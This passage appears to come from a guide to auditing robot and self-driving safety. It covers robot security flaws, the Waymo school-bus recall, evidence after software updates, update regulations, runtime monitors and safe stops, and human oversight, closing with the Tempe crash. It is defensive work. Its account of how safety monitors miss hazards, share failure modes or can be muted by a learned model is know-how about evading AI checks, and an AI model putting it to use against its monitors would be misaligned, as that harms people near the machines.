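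In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take full control of the computer that moves Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that one started over Bluetooth and relied on Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's key material to anyone with a valid account without checking that the account owned the robot. Unitree added the check in July. It released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not verified this, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

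An audit of the robot alone would have missed the cloud service's mistake. It would also have missed one at Shark, whose robot vacuums each had their own digital certificate, but with permissions so broad that one vacuum's certificate could be used to command others in the same region. Shark fixed this on its servers by 20 July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything. As a result, an auditor can't tell from the version number on the machine whether the fix is in place or whether someone has since undone it.

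*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compared six major four-legged platforms and describes one with signed firmware and a unique encryption key for each device, which shows that better protection is practical. It also found stark differences between manufacturers, so an auditor can't assume that a robot has these protections because a competitor's does.

Fixes are often hard to confirm. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of published flaws. Only 127 of its 255 robot-specific records had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. Some of the other 128 flaws may have been fixed without an announcement, but an auditor should treat them as unfixed until a test shows otherwise.

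### If the signature method becomes weak

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that while testing unreleased models, the two AI companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

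Outsiders can't yet tell whether the weaknesses affect the methods that robots use to check updates, but the auditor can still ask whether the manufacturer could replace the signature method on robots already in use. Sometimes it can't, because in many chips the first code that runs at start-up is permanent, including the signature method it contains. A small motor controller may also lack the memory for larger signatures. A signature under ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older method.

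The update that installs a new signature method is signed with the old one. Once attackers can forge old signatures, the robot can't tell the real update from a fake, and a technician may have to visit every machine. A manufacturer should therefore try the switch on a few robots now, even if it has no reason to think its current method is broken.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

None of these protections would have prevented Waymo's trouble with school buses, because Waymo itself issued the faulty update. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release of 20 August 2025 kept that feature but changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly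 calculated that it was blocking a priority vehicle, and drove on.

This account comes from Waymo's own report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the cars received a fix in stages from 5 to 17 November. Every car already had the fix when Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

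Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations in Austin, Texas, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. In early December the school district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

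On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the software fix for school bus incidents was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing, "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. The totals are confidential. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate.

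Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that the company also said it would answer the regulator's questions and supported further discussion of recall procedures for software that companies can update over time.

### Did the fix work?

The public figures don't show whether incidents became less frequent after the fix. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year has passed since. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before and 20 in the ten months after, two-thirds would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from five to two. With other totals, the rate could have stayed the same or risen.

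Waymo's figure is also incomplete, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires someone to record the car and the police to act on it. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's safety chief said in December 2025 that the updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this area. That could be true even if the fault remained, since Austin's schools cite thousands of human drivers a year.

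The Austin school district's police department compared Waymo unfavorably with human drivers. About 98% of drivers who received a citation in the autumn term didn't receive a second one, whereas Waymo had received 24 by mid-January. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because one piece of software drives the whole fleet and meets far more buses than any one person.

It would be fairer to compare violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the fix. Waymo should be able to calculate this, since its safety chief put the fleet's school-bus encounters at thousands a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

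An auditor would also have to sort the violations by cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January a car stopped correctly, then drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Atlanta's schools began their count in May 2025, so the August release can't have caused any of their nine violations that came before it. Waymo may have fixed the fault it found and still have had others that led to the same danger.

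### How much old evidence survives a change

As with a run of clean attempts, dividing 3 by the distance driven without an event gives the highest plausible event rate. After a million kilometres with no events, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3 per million kilometres. If the company then installs new software and drives 100,000 kilometres with no events, the bound from the new evidence alone is about 30 per million kilometres. The company can then support only a claim ten times weaker, even if the machine is safer than before.

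A large fleet can quickly build up mileage on new software after an update. In October 2025 Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so it needed about two days to drive a million kilometres. A warehouse with 20 robots that each travel 10 kilometres a day would need almost 14 years. If its supplier changes the software every month, the robots will never travel that far on one version. Distance can also be the wrong measure, since a million kilometres driven in July would include very few encounters with school buses.

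Companies therefore want to reuse old evidence, but engineers often either keep all of it or throw it all away. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes something in between. Its method is Bayesian: it starts with a stated belief and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Most Bayesian methods need a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but this one needs only a few statements about the prior. It then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would give.

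In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city, and the assessor wants to know whether it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor starts with three assumptions:

- there is an 80% chance that the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000;
- there is an 80% chance that the same is true of the summer rate;
- there is a 90% chance that summer is no worse than winter.

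With 200 summer scenarios and no failures, the method gives 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to about 89.9%, roughly the same increase as 120 more summer scenarios would give. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assumptions limit how far the confidence can rise.

Most of the confidence comes from the initial beliefs. Without them, 200 scenarios with no failures would support the same claim with only 18% confidence. An auditor who receives a figure produced this way should first ask where the 80% came from.

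A bigger difficulty with updates is that the example changes the season but not the software, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. Weather and traffic records can support the belief that a new season's conditions are no worse. In the example, difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. With new software, the tests themselves are supposed to establish that it is no worse than before. Waymo presumably believed that its August release was no worse than the software it replaced. The method is useful because it makes that belief explicit and shows what follows from it, but it can't justify it.

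After an update, it is safer to decide test by test which results still hold. If new map data adds an aisle, an old measurement of braking force is still valid, but an old test of whether the robot brakes in time doesn't cover the new aisle. Retraining a model can change many behaviours at once because they depend on the same weights, so the developer may have to repeat every test that involves the model.

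### Testing and releasing an update

A regression test checks that the machine can still do something it could do before. Testing only the changed part is not enough. Waymo's August release changed prediction, but the failure appeared when an existing feature used the new predictions. Tests also need to run long enough to catch the failure. Some cars stopped for the bus and then set off again, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass.

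One passing run per scenario is also weak evidence that an update is safe. If an update makes a car fail in 1 of every 50 encounters with a school bus, ten test runs have only an 18% chance of including a failure. It takes about 150 runs to raise the chance to 95%.

In a staged release, the company updates a few machines first and watches them before updating more. Each stage needs a minimum amount of relevant work as well as a minimum number of days. For example, if five robots in a fleet of 200 each make 20 trips a day, they complete 500 trips in five days. If the update causes an average of one failure per 1,000 trips, there is a 61% chance that the stage will end without a failure and the company will send the fault to the other 195 robots.

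When an update is a repair, a slow rollout leaves some machines running with the fault for longer. Waymo took 12 days to install its fix across the fleet. It reported in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, but the Austin district complained of five violations after that. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software. Without a record of the version on each car at the time of each event, nobody could tell whether the fix had failed or hadn't yet been installed.

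Rolling back to an earlier version can be the fastest remedy, but that version may have a known security flaw or be unable to read the new maps. A company can also narrow the operating conditions while it works on a fix. Waymo added restrictions for bad weather on the day of the flood incident. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. An auditor should ask what rule a company uses for such decisions and whether the rule was in writing before the incident.

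### UN vehicle rules and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Two United Nations regulations cover updates to road vehicles. R155 requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, watch for new attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. R156, which covers the updates themselves, requires manufacturers to check before each release whether the update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, seek a new or extended approval. They must also record the vehicle's configuration before and after each update. The vehicle must accept only authentic updates, and if one fails, it must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

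The EU has applied both regulations to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not apply them, so they did not govern Waymo's fix. Neither specifies how many kilometres or test runs an update needs. An R156 certificate is good evidence that a manufacturer has an update process, but weak evidence that any particular update made the vehicle safer.

Most other connected robots sold in the EU come under the Cyber Resilience Act, which excludes type-approved cars, medical devices and certified aircraft because they have their own rules. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess risks, deal with vulnerabilities and supply security updates throughout a declared support period. Its reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to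 send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

The Act requires an assessment when a product goes on sale and another only after a "substantial modification". Mayoral-Vilches (2026) objects in *Certifying Ghosts* that an unchanged product can become easy to attack, because AI agents keep finding flaws that were there from the start. He cites a study of 3,549 flaws in which the median time before attackers had a working exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. He proposes continuous defence by AI agents. His employer, Alias Robotics, develops this kind of defence, so his proposal deserves more caution than his diagnosis. The date of the last vulnerability search matters to an auditor at least as much as the date on the certificate.

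### Audit items for updates

Security specialists should carry out these checks on spare or restrained machines, with the owner's permission and without touching other customers' robots.

| Question | Evidence to demand | Check | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company know every route by which someone can change the machine? | A list of routes, including cloud services and ports, with the people who can use each; the change log | Make a harmless change through each route and look for it in the log; inspect the machine for unlisted ports and connections | An unlisted route, or a change that the log omits |
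| Does the machine refuse altered and outdated software? | The signing procedure; who controls the private key; the lowest version the machine accepts | Offer the machine a valid update with a small alteration, then a genuine old version with a known flaw | It installs either one, or checks signatures only at installation |
| Could a key or account from one machine control another? | Keys and permissions for each device and account | Use one test robot's credentials to request access to a second | The second robot or its cloud service accepts them |
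| Can the manufacturer replace the signature method in the field? | The method used by each component; a replacement plan with dates | Watch a trial replacement on a spare machine | No plan, or a component that can't change and has no replacement date |
| Can the operator stop and reverse a bad release? | The size of each release stage and the results that halt it; records of rollback drills | Cut the power during an update; order a rollback on a small group | The machine moves with incomplete software, or the rollback fails |
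| Has the developer rechecked everything the change could affect? | A list of changed parts and the safety claims that depend on them; all regression runs; reasons for keeping old evidence | Run the old and new versions through scenarios the auditor chose, including some the developer called unaffected | An unexplained worse result, or old evidence reused without a reason |
| Did the last safety fix remove the danger? | Events per relevant encounter before and after the fix, with the software version and cause of each | Recount a sample from outside records, such as school-bus cameras | The same harm continues without an explanation, or the company can supply only totals |

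## Runtime monitors and the safe state

Testing before release can miss a fault, as it did with Waymo's August update, so a machine also needs protection while it is moving. A runtime monitor watches the machine while it works and can limit, block or replace its actions. On the warehouse robot, it might be a small separate computer that cuts the speed whenever the scanner detects something within 2 metres, whatever route the planner has chosen.

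The model proposes actions to complete a task, and the runtime monitor only allows or blocks them. A person has to press an emergency stop, though a monitor may trigger the same circuit. A log only records events. If a company calls a dashboard its monitor, the auditor should ask what the dashboard can do to the motors when nobody is looking at it.

### Common designs

The simplest monitors enforce fixed limits. One might brake the robot if its wheels exceed 1.5 metres per second, or stop an arm that pushes harder than a set force. Engineers can test such limits thoroughly because they don't depend on interpreting the scene. For the same reason, they do little to stop the robot from hitting raised forks, which it can do at 1.4 metres per second without exceeding the speed limit.

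Another design, Simplex, keeps a simple, trusted controller ready to take over from a complex one. The hard part is choosing when to switch. Fully loaded and at top speed, the warehouse robot needs 1.43 metres to stop, and it travels 15 centimetres between readings, so the threshold for switching has to be a clear distance of at least 1.58 metres. If the threshold were 1.43 metres, the robot would carry on after a reading of 1.5 metres and have only 1.35 metres left at the next reading.

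A gate checks each action before the machine carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that can allow an action, modify it, deny it or refer it to a person. For example, it might let an arm grasp an object near people, but with less force and at a lower speed. Such a gate works best when the robot's planner requests named skills such as "grasp" or "navigate". Many newer models turn camera images directly into continuous movement, and a gate for those has to limit speeds and positions instead.

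### Silent failures

In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, Barak Or (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where a machine keeps running and appears normal while acting on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world, as the warehouse robot did when it collided with the raised forks.

Under the formal definition, a system fails silently if it approves an action that would be unacceptable if the true state of the world were known, or if it approves an action without enough evidence, even if the action turns out to be harmless. A robot that speeds past a blind corner has therefore failed silently even if nobody was behind it. Auditors can look for such failures before anyone gets hurt, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

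One of the review's examples is a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second. Its reaction time is 0.25 seconds, its brakes slow it at 1.6 metres per second squared, and its developer has added a margin of 0.2 metres. It therefore needs 0.95 metres to stop, but something blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor. A gate should refuse the command, whatever the model's confidence. The gate could instead lower the speed to 1 metre per second, at which the robot would need only about 0.76 metres to stop.

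The review covers eleven bodies of research, including robot models, safe control and filters for harmful instructions, and concludes that none of them provides a complete check between a model's proposal and the physical movement. For example, neither a language filter nor a motor controller checks whether the machine's map is out of date. The filter would pass the instruction "move to the target pallet" because it is harmless, and the controller would accept the resulting speed because it treats the map as correct.

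Or heads a company, STATE16, and did not test any monitors for the review. The review found that the field lacks a common method, but a careful manufacturer may still have combined the necessary checks on its own robot.

### A simulated trial of a monitor

Qin and colleagues tested their design only in simulation, using a robot arm on a mobile base. They ran 1,000 trials of each method. In half of them, the robot's planner requested an action it wasn't permitted to take. In the other half, the action was permitted at the start, but something then went wrong, such as excessive force or a person coming close.

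| Method | Forbidden actions blocked | Violations detected during the action | Violations after which the robot carried on unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| Stricter two-stage gate, modelled on an earlier system called RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Full design, with a gate and continuous monitoring | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

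The simpler two-stage gate blocked as many forbidden actions as the full design, but it could do nothing once an action had begun. An auditor who tests only whether a robot refuses bad commands would rate the two designs equally.

The 61.3% detection rate reflects settings the researchers chose, not how well a real monitor detects danger. They set the chance of detection at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the simulated environment, an average of 60%. When they raised the setting to its maximum, detection rose to 96.4% and unsafe continuation fell to zero. They say they chose lower settings to avoid false alarms, but the published comparison doesn't count false alarms during an action, so readers can't use it to tell which setting is best.

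### Coverage: which hazards the monitor can detect

A monitor's overall detection rate can hide poor detection of a serious hazard. In the same simulation, the full design detected 73.5% of speed violations but only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. By design, it checked for people only in the shared-workspace profile, one of four. On a real site, one wrong setting could leave a robot working among people with that check switched off.

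The overall rate also depends on the mix of hazards. In the simulation, about a sixth of the violations were cases of people coming too close. If half had been, with the other types sharing the rest equally, the overall rate would have been about 46%. An auditor should ask for a separate result for each hazard in each operating profile, and compare the list of hazards with what happens on the site.

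### Independence: whether the model and the monitor can make the same mistake

Stanford Law School gives the example of a robot whose model and safety layer use the same camera. If a pallet blocks the view, both may make the same error about what is behind it, and repeated checks don't help while the pallet is in the way. Two altitude sensors with a common cause of failure have the same weakness.

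Training data can also lead the model and the monitor to make the same mistakes. If neither was trained on scenes of a person carrying a mattress, a second camera may not help. The auditor can collect scenes that the model got wrong and count how many of those errors the monitor catches. The monitor's score on ordinary scenes is a poor substitute for this test, because the monitor is needed least in those scenes.

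Separate hardware can keep working when the main processor crashes. NVIDIA, for example, sells a robot computer with a "safety island", a section with its own power, clock and connections. The island can still make the wrong decision if the main processor sends it a false report that an aisle is clear.

### Timing: whether the monitor acts soon enough

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.5 seconds and 0.3 metres to stop. If the two are not to touch before the robot is still, the monitor must detect the person at a distance of at least

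S = v₁(t₁ + t₂) + v₂t₁ + d

where v₁ is the person's speed, v₂ the robot's speed, t₁ the reaction time, t₂ the stopping time and d the stopping distance.

| Movement | Normal delay | 0.3 seconds of extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Person, until the robot has stopped | 1.12 m | 1.60 m |
| Robot, before it starts to brake | 0.20 m | 0.50 m |
| Robot, while braking | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Separation needed | 1.62 m | 2.40 m |

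The extra delay adds about 0.8 metres because both of them keep moving during it. A busy processor or a slow wireless link could easily cause such a delay. The separation needed also increases with the person's speed, so someone jogging at 3 metres per second would need 2.6 metres even with the normal delay.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work close to people, calls this approach speed and separation monitoring. Its calculation uses the same basic terms and adds margins for measurement errors and for how far a person can reach past the point of detection. The specification also describes an alternative, power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch people but must keep force and pressure below set limits. ISO has since incorporated the specification into its 2025 standard for integrating industrial robots, ISO 10218-2, according to Humanoid Liability's *ISO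 25785 humanoid safety standards*.

The rule check is rarely the slow part. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, it nearly always took less than a microsecond. They expect messages between programs on a real robot to add at most half a millisecond per call. Cameras, image recognition, networks and brakes take much longer, so the auditor should measure the total time from when a person appears to when the robot stops.

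Counting interventions without their timing can also mislead. If a monitor responds to 95 of 100 dangerous commands but is too late for 20 of those 95, it has prevented at most 75. For this reason, Or proposes reporting both figures, along with the share of acceptable commands that the monitor interrupts.

### When stopping is dangerous

The safe state is the condition the machine should reach when something goes wrong. For the warehouse robot, it is usually standing still with the brakes on. For a drone in flight, it is a controlled landing, because stopping the motors would crash it, as happened to the MK30s.

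The right response can also change during a task. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) points out that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. An arm that freezes while pressing someone against a shelf keeps them trapped, and one that releases its grip may drop a heavy crate on them. The developer needs an approved way for the robot to exit each stage of the task, and the auditor can test these exits by choosing random moments to withdraw the robot's permission to continue.

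A safe state is harder to define for robots that have to balance. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that a category 0 stop usually makes a fixed arm safe but can make a walking humanoid fall, which may be worse than the original hazard. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint.

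Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, ran into this problem with its own safety equipment. Its *Built for the Real World* recounts that the company added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit would fall if communication between the two failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the joints powered until the robot has come to rest without falling. The stop requires a charged battery and working joints, so it can't prevent every fall. Agility still puts physical barriers around every Digit it has deployed.

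Other manufacturers try to make the fall less harmful. The founder of Neura Robotics told Mint that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This is the maker's description, so an auditor would want to see it happen with a load in the robot's hands and on a slope. The emergency stop on Rainbow Robotics' RBQ, a four-legged robot, makes the joints resist movement and stop responding to commands. The company's *Emergency stop procedures* advises users to allow up to about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors.

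### The Unitree G1 incident

A video that spread online in February 2026 shows a Unitree G1 humanoid losing its balance in front of a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to keep it upright, but it fell, thrashed its limbs and kicked him in the nose, making it bleed (Landymore, 2026, *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*).

The cause is uncertain. Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for another robotics firm, suggested that the G1's training had taught it to do whatever it took to stand up after a fall. This is technically plausible. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* describes controllers, produced with machine learning, that get humanoids up from many positions. But the video would look much the same if a balance controller had kept running after the robot hit the ground, or if a sensor had failed.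 Landymore adds that other G1s have often, but not always, thrashed after a fall. To determine the cause, an investigator would need the robot's records of which controller was active and what it commanded.

Under any of these explanations, the robot was on the ground with its motors still able to swing its legs, so it had not reached a safe state. A monitor could damp the joints after a fall and keep the robot from getting up until the monitor confirms that nobody is within reach. That check should not depend only on the robot's cameras, because one of them may be pressed against the floor.

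### ISO standards for balancing robots

No published ISO standard fully covers a balancing robot in a factory. The British standards body BSI described the gaps in the existing standards when a new one was still a proposal.

| Standard | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their integration | Does not address risks from the robot moving around |
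| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes balancing robots |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Does not address industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1, in draft | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Unfinished; excludes public places and homes |

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes the scope of a new standard, ISO 25785-1, which covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft open for consultation. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). A second part will cover how companies integrate such robots into their workplaces.

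The G1 in the video would probably fall outside the new standard even after publication, because it was performing for the public. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. ISO is separately drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which will contain rules common to industrial and service robots.

Until 2028, a claim that a humanoid "meets ISO 25785-1" can refer only to a draft, and the auditor should ask which version. Research may not fill the gap quickly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, which lagged behind the technology.

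### Should a learned model carry a safety function?

A safety function is one that people rely on to prevent injury, such as stopping for a pedestrian. There is a good case for the position in the title of Michael Bearman's EHS Today opinion article, *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). Engineers can list the ways a relay or a laser scanner fails, but nobody can list all the scenes a neural network will misread, and retraining may change its behaviour everywhere at once.

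Conventional standards for safety functions also set demanding targets. Performance level d under ISO 13849, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a company would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 200 robots working day and night would take about 20 months to reach that total, and would have to start again with each new version of the model. The target mainly concerns hardware faults. For faults in ordinary software, the standards set rules for how engineers specify and check the software, but these rules are hard to apply to a model that learned its behaviour from examples.

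Simple monitors often can't distinguish danger from normal work, which is the argument for context-aware ones. NVIDIA describes driverless forklifts that crawl or stop inside lorry trailers because their safety sensors wrongly register the cargo and walls as obstacles. Its proposed system watches the loading area through fixed cameras. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show no workers nearby, the system mutes the forklift's safety sensors. It switches them back on when someone enters. A second monitor also switches them back on if a camera is blocked, the lights dim or the images look unlike those in the training data.

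The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has examined the concept, but a concept review does not measure how often an installed system misses a worker. NVIDIA's software also discards reports that arrive too late. If it discards the report of a worker entering, the forklift's sensors might stay muted. An auditor should therefore test a slow connection as well as a broken one.

The strongest objection to a complete ban is that some hazards can't be recognised without a learned model. The warehouse robot's scanner will never detect raised forks, but a camera and a learned model might. A reviewer can reasonably accept modest evidence for a model that can only add stops to the scanner's, because its mistakes mostly cause delays if the machine can stop safely. It is also reasonable to demand the full evidence for a safety function before allowing a model to mute the scanner, because its mistakes could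 then injure someone.

Manufacturers are moving towards the second use. Agility Robotics plans to let its next humanoid work near people without barriers, using human detection that runs on NVIDIA's hardware. The company says this requires measuring how often the AI fails, detecting those failures, and continuing to check performance after deployment. These conditions are sensible, and the auditor should ask for the results.

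### Injected faults and false alarms

A monitor may go months without a real emergency, so testers create faults on purpose. They can freeze the scanner's data, crash the main computer, delay messages, or command the robot to enter a forbidden area. To pass, the monitor must detect the fault, act in time and bring the machine to a safe state, not just print a warning.

A review should also check what happens if the monitor itself fails. Qin and colleagues designed theirs to "fail closed", so all actions halt if the monitor crashes. A monitor that "fails open" lets the machine carry on unprotected. Failing closed suits a warehouse robot, but a drone in flight needs a backup that can land it.

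Fault injection gives limited evidence that a monitor works, since testers can inject only the faults they think of. Even a monitor that catches 60 injected faults in a row could still miss one in 20. Developers may also tune the monitor to the faults in their own test set, so the auditor should add some new ones.

False alarms do more harm when the danger is rare, because they make up a larger share of all alarms. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day and a person steps into a robot's path on five of them. A monitor that wrongly stops 1% of the other trips produces about 100 false alarms a day, so about 95% of its alarms are false even if it never misses a person. Staff who clear 100 false alarms a day will soon clear the real ones without checking.

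Needless stops can also cause accidents. A forklift driver following close behind may hit a robot that brakes for no reason, and a humanoid may fall each time it stops. The auditor should check the rates of false alarms and missed dangers at the same monitor setting, because a company can improve either rate by making the other worse.

### Audit items for monitors

These checks need dummies instead of people, and a harness or tether for any machine that could fall.

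| Question | Evidence to demand | Check | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a monitor cover every serious hazard in every operating profile? | A list matching each hazard to a monitor, a sensor and the profiles in which it is active | Stage each hazard in each profile, including a dummy close to the robot | A hazard with no monitor, or human detection switched off where people may be present |
| Could one fault mislead both the model and its monitor? | Diagrams of shared sensors, computers and power; a summary of both sets of training data | Block a shared sensor; crash the main computer; show the monitor scenes that the model got wrong | Both accept the same dangerous action |
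| Does the monitor act soon enough? | The separation calculation; the longest measured delays | Move a dummy into the robot's path while its processor and network are busy, and time the response until standstill | The measured delay requires more separation than the monitor allows |
| Does every stop end in a safe state? | The approved safe state for each task stage and fault, including loss of power | Order stops at random moments, with and without a load; place a dummy beside a fallen robot | The machine falls outside its cleared area, drops its load, traps the dummy or moves again with the dummy in reach |
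| Is the machine safe if the monitor itself fails? | The planned response to a crash, a lost connection and a slow connection | Shut down the monitor and delay its messages during movement | The machine carries on unprotected, or its response creates a new danger |
| Who or what can mute the monitor or loosen its settings? | Records of every muting and change; evidence for any learned model that can mute a safeguard | Mute a safeguard by the approved method, then send a dummy into the area | Protection stays off, or the records omit the change |
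| How often does the monitor miss a danger or raise a false alarm? | All injected-fault runs, including late responses; false alarms per trip at the same setting | Inject faults that the auditor chose, and count false alarms during normal work | An unexplained miss, or only an overall percentage |

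## Human procedures: operators, remote staff and bystanders

Designers often rely on people for whatever the model and its monitors can't handle. A remote assistant responds to a robotaxi's request for guidance, a worker switches off a robot before reaching into it, and a firefighter waves a driverless car out of the way. An audit should list everyone whose actions affect safety, including people who don't work for the company.

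| Role | What the person does | What the auditor should find out |
|---|---|---|
| On-site operator | Starts, watches and stops the machine, or takes over the driving in a test vehicle | Whether the operator is paying attention and has time to act |
| Remote assistant | Answers the machine's questions or suggests a route from a distance | What the assistant can see, and how many machines share one assistant |
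| Maintenance worker | Cleans, repairs and calibrates the machine, often within its reach | Whether the machine can move during the work |
| Emergency responder | Needs the machine to stop, move or stay away | How long that takes without special equipment |
| Bystander | Has no task, and may not know the machine is there | Whether safety depends on the bystander knowing what to do |

Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance and even a short delay can be dangerous. Job titles don't always make the difference clear. Tesla lets its remote assistants drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every command that remote staff can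 send.

### Written procedures and what people do

Suppose a warehouse's written procedure tells workers to shut down a robot before picking up anything it drops, and a restart takes four minutes. If the robots drop 15 items in a shift, following the rule takes an hour. Some workers will probably start reaching in while the robot is on.

Records from ordinary days can reveal such shortcuts. If the warehouse recorded 15 dropped items and only two shutdowns, workers probably picked up the other 13 with the power on. The auditor should also visit during a night shift and a busy period, and ask workers to demonstrate the job instead of describing it. People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so a good demonstration doesn't outweigh bad records. Workers will also hide their shortcuts if the auditor gives their names to managers. In this case, a faster restart would probably help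 more than another training course.

### The Tempe death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's report on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking was designed to handle. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was always off when Uber's computer was driving. The design therefore depended on the operator in the driver's seat. She had been operating the vehicle for about 19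 minutes and was looking down at a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber could have reviewed its operators' behavior using a camera in the cabin, but it rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each test vehicle from two to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

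A second operator might have noticed Herzberg, or at least the first operator's phone. But two people can also distract each other, or each assume the other is watching, so an auditor should ask for evidence that a second operator helps.

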